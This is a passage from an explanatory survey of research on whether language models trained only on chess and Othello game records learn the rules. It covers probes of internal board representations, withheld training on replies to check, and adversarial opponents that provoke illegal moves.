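|---|---|---|
| *En passant* capture | 1 in 35 games | *Games analyzed* |
| Underpromotion, all players | 1 in 256 games | paralogical |
| Underpromotion, both players above 2000 | 1 in 586 games | *underpromotion statistics* |
| Promotion to a bishop, all players | 1 in 2,070 games | paralogical |
| Underpromotion that was the best move, both players above 2000 | 1 in 13,000 games | *underpromotion statistics* |

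The figure for *en passant* is the least certain. *I Analyzed 14 Million Chess Games* reports only about half as many of these captures per game. But it also reports half as many pieces jumped by knights, so its program probably missed some moves.

A model trained on millions of games has plenty of *en passant* captures to learn from, even though they make up only about one move in 2,400. At the rate in the table, 16 million games would include more than 450,000 of them, and 500,000 games about 14,000.

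It gains less from learning them, though. A model that never predicted *en passant* would lose accuracy on one move in 2,400, and its legal-move rate would hardly fall, because a player is almost never forced to capture this way. But if the model failed to track that the captured pawn had left the board, it might later make an illegal move with that pawn.

Exceptions to rare rules are even rarer than the rules themselves. An *en passant* capture removes two pawns from the same rank at once, which can open a line from an enemy rook to the player's own king. The capture is then illegal, even though neither pawn is pinned in the usual way. A model could see hundreds of thousands of *en passant* captures but very few positions where this exception applied.

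### How people fill the gap

One reply is that people face the same gap and still end up with the same rules. The usual example is a child learning to speak. Johnson (2004) describes an argument that children get no information about which sentences are wrong, so something must stop them from learning a language that allows too many sentences. According to the argument, this must be an innate ability specific to language. Many cognitive scientists have seen Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this problem, though Johnson notes that they disagree about what it shows. The theorem doesn't require anything specific to language. A general limit on the rules a child considers would be enough, and the frequencies of the sentences the child hears might be too.

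Most chess players learn the rules from words, so they never face the gap. Opponents also object when they try an illegal move, which gives them the invalid examples that Gold's learner lacks. A fairer comparison for a model trained on game records would be a person who learned chess only by watching. Even this person would bring a lot of knowledge. They would expect solid pieces to block each other and would assume that both players wanted to win. If they guessed that losing the king loses the game, that one guess would explain why players don't move into check and don't move pinned pieces.

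A model trained only on game records starts without any of this, so any further constraint has to come from the network's design and training. One such constraint is the network's size. Balogh and Jelasity's models had 86 million adjustable numbers, and their largest set of games contained 1.1 billion moves, so the models could not store all the games. They found regularities instead, but these need not be the rules of chess. General-purpose models such as o3 have another source of constraint, because their training text also includes the rules in words.

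## What models trained only on game records learn

A network trained only on records of chess or Othello games can learn to play legal moves almost every time. Researchers showed this with small models between 2021 and 2024, then examined the models' internals to find out what they had learned. In November 2026, two researchers removed the examples of one rule from the training data and measured how much of the rule the model learned anyway.

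### Early results in chess and Othello

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a network on chess games written as pairs of squares, such as "f1b5" for a bishop that goes from f1 to b5. They then gave the model the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game followed by "f1", and checked whether the piece on f1 could legally reach the square that the model wrote next. The model gave a legal square in 74.0 per cent of 1,000 tests after training on 15,000 games, 92.9 per cent after 50,000, and 97.7 per cent after 200,000.

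In these tests, the prompt named the piece that the player actually moved next. When it named another piece that could legally move, the best result fell from 97.7 to 91.9 per cent. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that the other piece may have had legal moves but no sensible ones. Balogh and Jelasity's models later had the same difficulty with bad moves.

The researchers trained another version of the model on games in which some moves included a letter for the type of piece. They could then give it a game followed by "N" and test whether it named a square with a knight on it. After training on 200,000 games, it named a square with the right type of piece in at least 99.6 per cent of tests. It still chose an illegal destination in 3 per cent of tests, or 7 per cent when the prompt named a piece that the player had not moved. This suggests that it was better at locating pieces than at identifying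 where they could go. The comparison is rough, because locating one bishop is easier than locating every piece that might block it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, reported lower error rates in Othello. Their model, Othello-GPT, had about 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It read each move as one of 60 symbols, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. The team trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. They then checked whether each copy's most probable next move was legal in games it had not seen. The copy trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, the copy trained on championship games 5.17 per cent, and an untrained model 93.29 per cent.

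To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with one of Othello's four possible first moves, and trained a new copy on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Some boards in the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the model receives only the moves, not the board, so it can't have been looking up stored games.

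### The number of games and the kind of game

Li and colleagues' two training sets differed in kind, but one was also nearly 180 times larger than the other. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of network on sets of different sizes, which helps to separate the two explanations. These are the shares of illegal moves for GPT-2, an early OpenAI design similar to Othello-GPT, trained from scratch:

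| Training games | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 113,000 | 5.6% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 13.6% |
| 2 million | not tested | 10.4% |
| About 24 million | not tested | under 0.1% |

Models trained on random games did no better than models trained on a similar number of championship games, and often did worse. The very low error rate of the original Othello-GPT therefore seems to come mainly from the number of games. However, Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of games it had trained on, and championship games may be easier because players repeat familiar openings. Increasing the number of random games from 200,000 to 2 million made little difference, but with 24 million nearly all the errors disappeared. A researcher who stopped at 2 million might have concluded that this type of network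 could not learn the rules.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that Li and colleagues' championship model did badly because it had too few games. He therefore trained two chess models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The smaller model's moves were legal 99.6 per cent of the time, and the larger model's 99.8 per cent. In a sample of 100 games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn. Human games can therefore be enough to train a model that almost always makes legal moves, if there are many of them.

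The remaining errors are more common just after a pass. An Othello player who has no legal move must pass, but the game record doesn't mark this, so the model has to infer that the other player moves twice in a row. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the published Othello-GPT and found that its first choice was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94 per cent. Just after a pass, its first choice was legal 98.67 per cent of the time, an error rate more than 20 times the overall rate.

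These figures also count only the model's most probable move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gave to all illegal moves. The total rose during the game and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58. This matters if a program picks moves at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one.

### How a probe reads the board

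A legal-move rate doesn't show how a model arrives at its moves. Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. The network processes each move in eight stages, called layers, and after each layer its internal activity is a list of 512 numbers. The method works like this:

1. The researchers run a game through the trained model and save the 512 numbers from one layer at, say, move 20.
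2. An ordinary Othello program works out what is on each square at that point.
3. The researchers repeat this for many positions and train a probe to tell from the numbers whether one square, such as E6, is black, white or empty. The model itself doesn't change.
4. They test the probe on positions it has not seen, and do the same for the other squares.

At the best layer, the probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26.2 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. That is still much better than guessing, because the numbers inside an untrained network contain some information about the moves it was given. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline like this one.

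Li and colleagues got these results with probes that had an extra layer. Simpler probes, called linear because they only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry this raised that the more powerful probes, rather than the model, might have computed the board from traces of the moves.

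*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers used linear probes in 2023 to read the board from the model's internal activations. The probes classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. They got more than 99 per cent of squares right from the end of the fourth layer onwards. A linear probe is too simple to work out which discs have flipped, so the model must have done so itself. Recording discs by player rather than colour makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the model needs only one version of each rule.

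A probe could still get many squares right by knowing only who first placed a disc on each one. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compared the probes' results with an imaginary board where discs never flip, and concluded that the evidence for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

In chess, Karvonen's linear probes classified each square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour. They were right about 99.6 per cent of squares in the larger model, compared with about 75 per cent in an untrained one. That still leaves an average of one wrong square in every four boards, though some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

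### Changing the internal board

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To test for this, researchers change the information and see whether the predicted moves change with it. In Othello, Li and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They gave the model the start of a game and read its internal board with the probes.
2. They chose one disc, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the 512 numbers little by little until the probe reported a black one.
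3. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise partly restore the original disc from information about earlier moves.
4. They let the model finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the changed board.

If the changed board had ten legal moves, for example, researchers took the model's ten most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Measured against the new board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 tests, which used boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could therefore apply the rules to boards that its training games could not have contained, at least when researchers set the board inside the model. However, later work questions how far models rely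 on the boards that probes find.

Karvonen used a simpler change on the chess models:

*x′ = x − αp*

Here *x* is the list of 512 numbers, *p* is the probe's list of weights for a particular piece on a particular square, such as "my pawn on c2", and *α* sets the strength of the change. Karvonen used this change to delete a piece that the model was about to move, without altering the game record, and counted how many of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece. For the larger model, the share rose from 40.5 per cent to 92.0 per cent after the change. The change was fairly crude, and in one example it also made the model's other pawns less distinct, so some of the remaining 8 per cent may not be failures to apply the rules.

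The chess models had also learned about the players' skill. By probing the larger model's activity, Karvonen could usually determine whether a game was between strong or weak players. After 20 random opening moves, this model won only 16.7 per cent of games against Stockfish's weakest level. When Karvonen adjusted its activity towards "strong player", it won 43.2 per cent. This may be because random moves resemble those of weak players, so the model predicts the moves that weak players would make next. If so, a model trained to predict the next move can play worse than its knowledge of the game allows.

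### Many local rules

The probes show that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board, but not how. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined the model's internal calculations. Their best guess was that the model uses many independent rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board, whereas a person who knows Othello applies one rule about outflanking everywhere.

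One of these rules applies when a player has just moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It makes the model more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, but not if B4 or C4 already belonged to the player who moved. In those cases the model takes longer to reach the correct board, because other rules in later layers have to outweigh the mistake.

The model seems to find legal moves in a similar way. G1 is a legal move, for instance, if the opponent has a disc on F1 and the player has one on E1. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns in Othello, 15 to 18 for each square. For about three-quarters of these patterns, they found a neuron, a single unit of the network, that detected the pattern almost perfectly, either alone or with other patterns that allow the same move. The model therefore has one detector for outflanking along a row from G1 and another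 for G2, as if it had learned the rule separately for each square.

Singh and colleagues automated the search and found that short logical rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For moves to squares away from the centre, this nearly eliminated the probability the model gave the move in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly help the model find legal moves, but it usually still gave the move some probability without them, so it must have other ways of finding it.

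Some commenters on the post by Lin and colleagues doubted that a network of this kind could do much better. Whether a disc flips depends on earlier flips, so the obvious method of updating the board can take up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has only eight layers. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. A collection of local rules that covers every case correctly produces the same moves as someone who knows the general rule.

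The difference between a general rule and a collection of local rules would show in cases that the training games hardly cover, where the general rule still applies but the local rules may have a gap. Lin and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT's few illegal moves may come from such gaps, though they had not yet checked this.

### Removing the lessons about check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, deliberately left a gap in a model's training. A chess player in check may be able to escape by moving the king, capturing the attacking piece, or blocking its line of attack with another piece. All three options follow from the rule that a move may not leave the player's own king in check. Players are in check in about 7 per cent of positions, and for those positions the researchers switched off the adjustments that normally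 follow each prediction. The replies to check were still part of the games given to the model, but it was never trained to predict them.

They then gave the model 8,313 new positions in which the player to move was in check. A model with 64 million parameters put 0.48 of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 0.02 for a model trained in the usual way. By this measure, the first model had largely failed to learn the rule.

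The model didn't exclude the moves that a check made illegal, but it had learned a lot about how to answer a check. The researchers set aside the illegal moves and looked at positions with at least two legal replies. The legal reply that the model ranked as most probable was the human player's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the fully trained model and 30 per cent for picking a legal reply at random.

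Some of this knowledge came from related positions, where the player is not in check but would be after moving a pinned piece or putting the king on an attacked square. Marosi and Antal estimated how much the rest of the training contributed to the model's handling of check. This contribution fell by 63 per cent when they also switched off learning in the related positions. Switching it off in random sets of positions reduced the contribution by only 33 or 19 per cent, roughly in line with the number of positions removed. So learning one application of the rule helps the model with another.

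The researchers also trained models that learned from only a fraction *f* of the replies to check. They measured the odds of a legal reply, meaning the probability on legal moves divided by the probability on moves that leave the king attacked. For models at the same general level of play, the odds in a given position follow a simple formula:

*odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)*

For example, if the odds were 50 to 1 with all the lessons and 1 to 1 with none, a model with a tenth of the lessons would reach 5.9 to 1. A version of this formula predicted the odds for 15 small chess models with a typical error of about 4 per cent.

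Even a large number of examples can be too few if they make up a small share of the training. The 64-million-parameter model trained on a tenth of the replies to check still saw roughly a million of them, yet its odds of a legal reply were only about a quarter of the fully trained model's. Keeping all the replies but giving each a tenth of the usual weight had the same effect in smaller models. Marosi and Antal's explanation is that the model partly treats a position with a check like similar positions without one, so what it learns from the two kinds of position gets mixed. If the model had a clear, separate rule for check, a million examples should have been enough.

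### Models that had never seen a check

The first model's training games still included players' replies to check, and it might have learned something from them even though it was never trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models only on games without a check, about 9 per cent of the games they had. They tested these models on the first check in each of about 1,700 new games. In positions with more than one legal reply, the legal reply the models ranked highest matched the player's 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models. Always picking the legal move that is most common overall would match about 40 per cent of the time.

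The researchers also made pairs of boards to test whether a model can tell legal replies from illegal ones, since matching the player's choice doesn't show this. In each pair, the same piece stood on the same square and had the same two candidate moves, A and B. On the first board, A ended the check and B illegally left the king attacked. On the second, B ended the check and A didn't. Neither move was a capture or gave check, so neither stood out for those reasons. A model succeeded only if it preferred the legal move on both boards, so one that always preferred A would fail.

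| Parameters | Probability on legal replies: no checks in training | Probability on legal replies: full training | Right on both boards: no checks in training | Right on both boards: full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 24 million | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 64 million | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 163 million | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Tossing a coin for each board would give a score of 0.25. Models that had never seen a check had therefore learned a good deal about which moves would end one, and the larger models had learned more. Many of the 18,701 pairs share a game, which could distort the result, but the scores were still 0.57 to 0.72 when the researchers used each game only once.

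The models did much worse when measured by the total probability they gave to legal replies. Even the largest put nearly half its probability on something other than a legal reply, and making the models bigger hardly helped. In an actual game, a model has to reject every illegal move on the board, which is harder than preferring a legal move to one particular illegal move.

### Knight checks and blocks

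Marosi and Antal then tested whether learning to answer one kind of check would help with another. No piece can block a check from a knight, because knights jump, so the player has to move the king or capture the knight. Sometimes the only legal reply to a check from a bishop, rook or queen is to block it. The researchers trained the smallest model in the table, which had never seen a check, on 3,072 replies to knight checks.

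| Extra training | Probability on legal replies to knight checks | Probability on legal replies when only a block is legal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 3,072 replies to knight checks | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3,072 blocks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 3,072 ordinary moves | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Training on knight checks made the model much better at answering knight checks but no better at blocking, and training on blocks did not help it answer knight checks. A person who understood from the first set of examples that the king may not stay in check would probably improve at both. The model seems instead to have learned which kinds of move tend to answer which kinds of check.

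The knight examples don't seem to have taught the model to avoid blocks. None of the 3,072 replies to knight checks was a block, so the model could reasonably have learned that blocking does not end a check, but the drop from 0.39 to 0.35 was no larger than after practice on ordinary moves. The experiment was small, with one training run for each kind of example and only 92 test positions where a block was the only legal reply. It used a model of 9.7 million parameters, and a larger one might generalise better.

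### Returning the missing lessons

After Marosi and Antal switched learning in check positions back on for the 64-million-parameter model, the probability it gave to moves that ignored the check fell from 0.48 to 0.14 within eight training steps. Those steps covered about a million moves, of which only about 75,000 were replies to check. The probability it gave to legal replies rose from 0.44 to 0.73, mostly because it moved its king more often. Its ranking of the legal replies hardly changed, which is consistent with it having learned how to rank them earlier.

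For a longer comparison, the researchers measured how much training a model needed to put 0.6 of its probability on legal replies. A new model of this size needed about 110 million moves. A model that had trained on everything except the replies to check needed far fewer once they returned, and the number fell as its earlier training increased:

| Earlier training without the lessons | Training needed after they return, as a share of the amount needed from scratch |
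|---|---|
| 97 million moves | 10.9% |
| 193 million moves | 0.9% |
| 644 million moves | 0.25% |

At the latest point in each chess model's training, the share was between 0.10 and 0.78 per cent. This range excludes 50 preparatory steps that contained no lessons about check. With them included, the range is 3.1 to 7.5 per cent.

Unsurprisingly, a model already trained on the rest of chess needs less training to learn the replies to check than a new model, which has to learn the whole game as well. To test whether the earlier training had prepared the model for this rule in particular, the researchers scrambled the rule by replacing the correct move in every check position with another, always using the same substitute for a given move. New models learned the scrambled rule almost exactly as fast as the real one. But models already trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much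 training for the scrambled rule as for the real one.

One of the small models needed about 10 per cent of the usual training for the scrambled rule, but only 0.8 per cent for the real one. Its general ability to read chess positions, which helps with either rule, cut the training needed roughly tenfold. For the real rule, what it had already learned about safe and unsafe kings cut the training by a further factor of more than ten.

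The returned lessons changed a 64-million-parameter model's weights by only about 1.5 per cent in overall size. When the researchers added the same change to later versions of that model, without further training, the probability those versions gave to legal replies rose from between 0.37 and 0.48 to between 0.58 and 0.65.

A model's score before the lessons returned was a poor predictor of how quickly it would learn. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal trained a model on written codes for molecules but withheld the lessons about a digit that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the right digit a probability of only 0.0004 before the lessons returned, but 0.36 two training steps after.

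These chess models learned the rule about check as several partly related parts. They learned about pins, attacked squares, king moves and blocks to different degrees and partly from different examples. Learning about pins and attacked squares helped them with check, but practice on knight checks did not help them with blocks. A move that leaves the king in check is good evidence that such a model has a gap in one part of the rule, but weak evidence about the other parts or about how much more training the model would need.

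## Searching for games in which a model breaks the rules

A program can make legal moves almost every time without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only rule is that nobody may use a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

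A chess model's legal-move rate can overstate how well the model has learned the rules if ordinary games seldom reach the positions where it gets a rule wrong. To find such errors, researchers have compared a model's predictions across related games and written programs that play against the model and steer it towards an illegal move.

### Two routes to the same board

Vafa and colleagues' compression test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board state. In Othello, F5 F6 E6 and E6 F6 F5 are such a pair. Both leave Black with discs on E4, D5, E5, E6 and F5 and White with discs on D4 and F6, with White to move. The same replies, including F4, are therefore legal after both lists. If a model accepts F4 after one list and rejects it after the other, it is responding to the order of the moves instead of the board.

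The researchers' distinction test uses two different boards. After F5 F6, Black can play E6, which traps the white disc on E5. After F5 D6, the move E6 traps nothing and is illegal. To show that it can tell the boards apart, a model has to accept E6 on the first and reject it on the second. Accepting C4 on both doesn't show this, because C4 is legal on both. Some pairs of boards allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal several turns later, so the researchers also compared longer continuations.

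A language model gives every move some probability, so the researchers counted a move as accepted if its probability was above 1 per cent. They tested the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games and on random games:

| Measure | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board: continuations matched | 0% | 98% |
| Different boards: real differences that the model detected | 27% | 100% |
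| Different boards: differences in the model's predictions that were real | 65% | 99% |

They also let each model generate whole games, sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both models produced only legal games. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement at each move, 66 per cent of the championship model's games were legal, and with a 10 per cent chance, only 5 per cent were. At least 97 per cent of the other model's games stayed legal. At the 1 per cent setting, fewer than half of 60-move games would include a replacement, so the championship model must have made an illegal move in most of the games that did.

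The championship model's score of zero on the compression test is less bad than it sounds. For each pair, the researchers generated 30 continuations to the end of the game, and a single mismatch anywhere counted as a failure. If a model's predictions matched at 99.9 per cent of moves, and the mismatches were independent, it would still fail about 78 per cent of pairs with 30 continuations of 50 moves each. The 1 per cent threshold is also a problem, because a model trained on championship games gives little probability to legal moves that strong players avoid, and a slight change in its estimate of a move's popularity may push that move across the threshold.

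The choice of threshold can greatly change the scores. Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on models trained on routes through Manhattan. When they lowered the threshold from 1 per cent to one in a million, one model's compression score rose from 0.46 to 0.99, but the share of real differences it detected fell from 100 to 11 per cent.

The games with replaced moves are stronger evidence against the championship model because it made actual illegal moves in them. They don't show that a model learns the rules better from random games, though, since the random training set was also far larger.

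### An opponent that tries to cause illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by looking for a sequence of legal moves after which the model chooses an illegal one. A model is sound if it always moves legally after legal play, so one such sequence proves that the model is not sound.

The study covered 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three of the sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The others contained 500,000 expert games, 8 million games that Stockfish played against other chess programs, and 16 million human games from Lichess. One training method was ordinary next-move prediction. Another trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. The other two methods were the same as these, but also trained the model to report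 the piece on every square.

Each test game began with ten moves from a training game, five by each player. A program then played White, always legally, and the model replied for Black with its most probable move. The program succeeded if the model wrote an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game had ended. Balogh and Jelasity repeated this from 1,000 openings for each model, using five ways to choose White's moves:

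- **Search for illegal replies:** for each legal White move, the program finds the illegal reply to which the model would give the most probability. It plays the White move for which this probability is highest.
- **Board confusion:** the program plays the move after which a probe makes the largest error in reading the board from the model's internal activity.
- **Unlikely moves:** it plays the legal move that the model considers least probable, a method taken from Vafa and colleagues.
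- **Random moves:** it picks any legal move.
- **The model's favourite moves:** it plays the legal move that the model considers most probable for White.

For example, suppose White has three legal moves, and the most probable illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2, 10 and 40 per cent. The search plays the third. If the model gives some legal reply a probability above 40 per cent, it still replies legally, and the search tries again on its next turn.

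### How often the models failed

The search succeeded in 97.2 to 99.9 per cent of games against the three models trained on random games by ordinary next-move prediction, and in about 39 per cent against the model trained the same way on 16 million human games. Balogh and Jelasity also tried a version of the search that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. The table gives results for this version, and only for models with ordinary training. The last three columns give the share of games in which the model failed.

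| Training games | Legal-move rate in test games | Random moves | Model's favourite moves | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95% | 42% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% | 17% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 expert | 96.40% | 82% | 51% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 99.77% | 15% | 19% | 64% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 11% | 29% | 48% |

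The models trained on 10 million random games and on 16 million human games had almost the same legal-move rate, but against an opponent that moved at random, the model trained on random games failed six times as often. Part of the reason may be that the model trained on human games plays better chess. Its games against the random opponent continued for about 50 moves on average, counting both players' moves, compared with about 107 for the other model. Few of these shorter games ended in an error, so the model was presumably winning quickly, which gave it fewer chances to make one. Even after allowing for the difference in length, the model trained on random games failed several times as often per move.

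The model with the highest legal-move rate, 99.98 per cent, was trained on the human games to give all legal options equal probability. It still broke the rules in 91 per cent of games against a random opponent. Most of these failures came after move 150, the length of the longest training games. A model that gives good and bad moves equal probability doesn't learn to win, so its games run long. The late failures may have little to do with chess, because the network design, GPT-2, has a separate set of learned numbers for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusts the numbers for places it doesn't reach. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with another design, LLaMA. Some of these could continue legally after move 150, but as a group they were even less sound, and most of their errors came earlier.

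More training games made the models harder to defeat. Against models trained on 500,000 random games, the original search needed an average of 21 moves after the opening. The average rose to 28 moves for models trained on 2 million random games and 52 for those trained on 10 million.

Whether models do better when trained on random or human games depends on what researchers measure. Models trained on random games gave probability to a set of moves closer to the full set of legal moves, which agrees with Vafa and colleagues' results. But a model needs only one legal move at each turn, and in the large sets, models trained on human games chose a legal move more reliably.

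That advantage shrank when Balogh and Jelasity replaced the usual opening with random legal moves and retested the model trained on 16 million human games. The original search succeeded in 39 per cent of games from familiar openings, 67 per cent after 20 random moves and 86 per cent after 60. Random play by White succeeded in 11, 24 and 50 per cent. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) gives a likely reason. Good results on human games may come partly from memorised openings and common arrangements of pieces, which soon disappear in random play.

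### What kinds of errors the models made

Some of the failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended, rather than illegal moves. These made up slightly more than half of the original search's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games. They were also the main failure of the model trained on human games when White played the moves the model ranked highest. It failed in 29 per cent of those games, but wrote an illegal move in only 3 per cent. This may be partly because about 70 per cent of its training games had stopped early.

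Balogh and Jelasity sorted the illegal moves by type. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving the opponent's piece, clearly means that the model represents the board incorrectly, but these errors were not the main problem. In every model, the most common errors included moving a piece that had no legal move, for instance because it could not stop a check, and a mixed group that included jumping over pieces and castling illegally. An incorrect representation of the board could cause these errors, but so could a gap in the rules the model learned. The search produced more errors of these two kinds than the other opponents did.

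The models also differed in which pieces they moved illegally. Most of the illegal moves were king moves for models trained on random games or trained to spread their probability evenly, and pawn moves for models trained by ordinary prediction on the large sets of human or computer games. This difference would be hard to explain if the errors were spread at random over all the rules of chess.

### Whether the models use the board that probes find

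The board-confusion method caused illegal moves less often than random moves did, though it should have worked well if the models used the board that the probes read. It succeeded in 54 per cent of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67 per cent for random moves. Against the model trained on human games, it succeeded in about 6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for random moves. The method did make the probes less accurate, so its poor results weren't due to a failure to confuse them.

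Balogh and Jelasity found three more signs that the probed board had little effect on the predicted move:

- Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves made the reports almost perfect. For the human games, accuracy on squares with pieces rose from 92 to 99.99 per cent. But the legal-move rate went from 99.85 to 99.83 per cent.
- The researchers calculated which change to the model's final internal activity would most improve its move prediction, and which would most improve the probe's reading. The two directions were almost at right angles, so a small change that helped one would barely affect the other.
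- When the board-confusion method drew an illegal move from the model trained on human games, that move would have been legal on the board the probe read in only 19 per cent of cases. For the version also trained to report the board, the figure was 2 per cent. A misread board therefore can't explain most of these errors.

They conclude that in most of their models the probed board plays no causal part in the prediction. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Karvonen, in which changing a model's internal board changed its predicted moves to match. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) obtained a similar result in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. When they changed one or more squares on Othello-GPT's internal board in 1,000 test positions, its predictions fitted the new board with close to zero errors on average.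 Trying several strengths of change for each position made a good result easier to get, but changes with no causal effect would not have produced it.

Both findings could be right, because the researchers looked at different parts of the networks. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, while Lee and colleagues made changes in every layer. A model might use the board in earlier layers to choose its move, leaving a copy in the last layer that no longer affects the prediction. The board-confusion results would then show that a probe on the last layer doesn't reliably reveal what caused an error, but not that the model works without a board.

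A model may also have information about legality that doesn't affect its choice of move. Cao and colleagues found that simple probes of Othello-GPT's internal activity could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke. They leave open whether that information helps the model choose its moves.

### Whether a counterexample shows that a model learned no rules

A model that makes a single illegal move isn't sound, but it may still have learned some of the rules. A model that had learned none of them would make illegal moves most of the time, as the untrained Othello model did. The model trained on human games rarely made an illegal move in ordinary play, and it finished about 61 per cent of games without one against an opponent that could check its probability for every illegal reply.

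The search results are better evidence that the remaining errors are not isolated accidents. For the models trained on random games, the search found games in which they broke the rules from nearly every one of 1,000 openings. It also worked when the models chose at random among their four most probable options at each step instead of always taking the top one. Balogh and Jelasity therefore argue that the search finds whole regions of play where a model's knowledge has gaps. On this evidence, the models learned rules that cover most ordinary play but fail in many positions that an opponent can reach by legal moves.

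People might also break the rules if an opponent knew before every move which illegal reply tempted them most, but no human opponent knows this. The novices in Sheridan and Reingold's study rarely chose illegal moves, but the positions they saw were designed to suggest inferior moves, not illegal ones.

Research on the board game Go suggests that a tailored opponent can expose weaknesses that people don't share. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which a Go-playing program fell into a trap set by a program trained to exploit it. The losing program missed an escape that "even a human who has only played for a few months" might have found. Its mistake was a bad move but a legal one. An attacker trained against people instead might have found weaknesses that the program lacks.

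For a fair comparison, researchers could recruit people who, when playing blindfold, make legal moves about as often as the model does in ordinary games. They could train a program on these players' illegal moves to predict what leads to them, then use it to choose legal moves likely to provoke errors from new players. The model's opponent would also have to work from past errors, without access to the model's probabilities. If people then broke the rules about as often as the model, its illegal moves would be weak evidence that it lacks the rules. The evidence of a gap in what the model had learned would be much stronger if people mostly lost track of pieces and corrected themselves when shown the board, while the model kept breaking the same rule in unrelated positions.

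## Rules in positions unlike the training games

A rook moves along its file or rank on every board, including boards that have never occurred in a game. A model that has learned the rules, and not just the habits of ordinary play, should therefore move legally even in out-of-distribution positions, which are of a kind absent or extremely rare in its training. Two groups of researchers tested this by asking models for one move on each of a set of unfamiliar boards, and their results seem to conflict. A network trained only on chess moved legally on 90 to 99.6 per cent of the unfamiliar boards. General-purpose models from Google and Anthropic, answering with little or no extended reasoning, failed to give a legal move on more than half of the boards with randomly placed pieces.

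### A network that never saw an extra queen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, started with about 528 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Each training example paired a FEN string with the move that Stockfish rated best, so the network didn't have to keep track of earlier moves. Its output was one of 1,968 possible moves, such as "e2e4", and nothing prevented that move from being illegal.

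Before training, the researchers removed every board on which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens. They also removed boards on which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds of board can arise only after a pawn promotes. This removed about 2.5 million positions, roughly one in 200, and the team trained a 270-million-parameter network on the rest.

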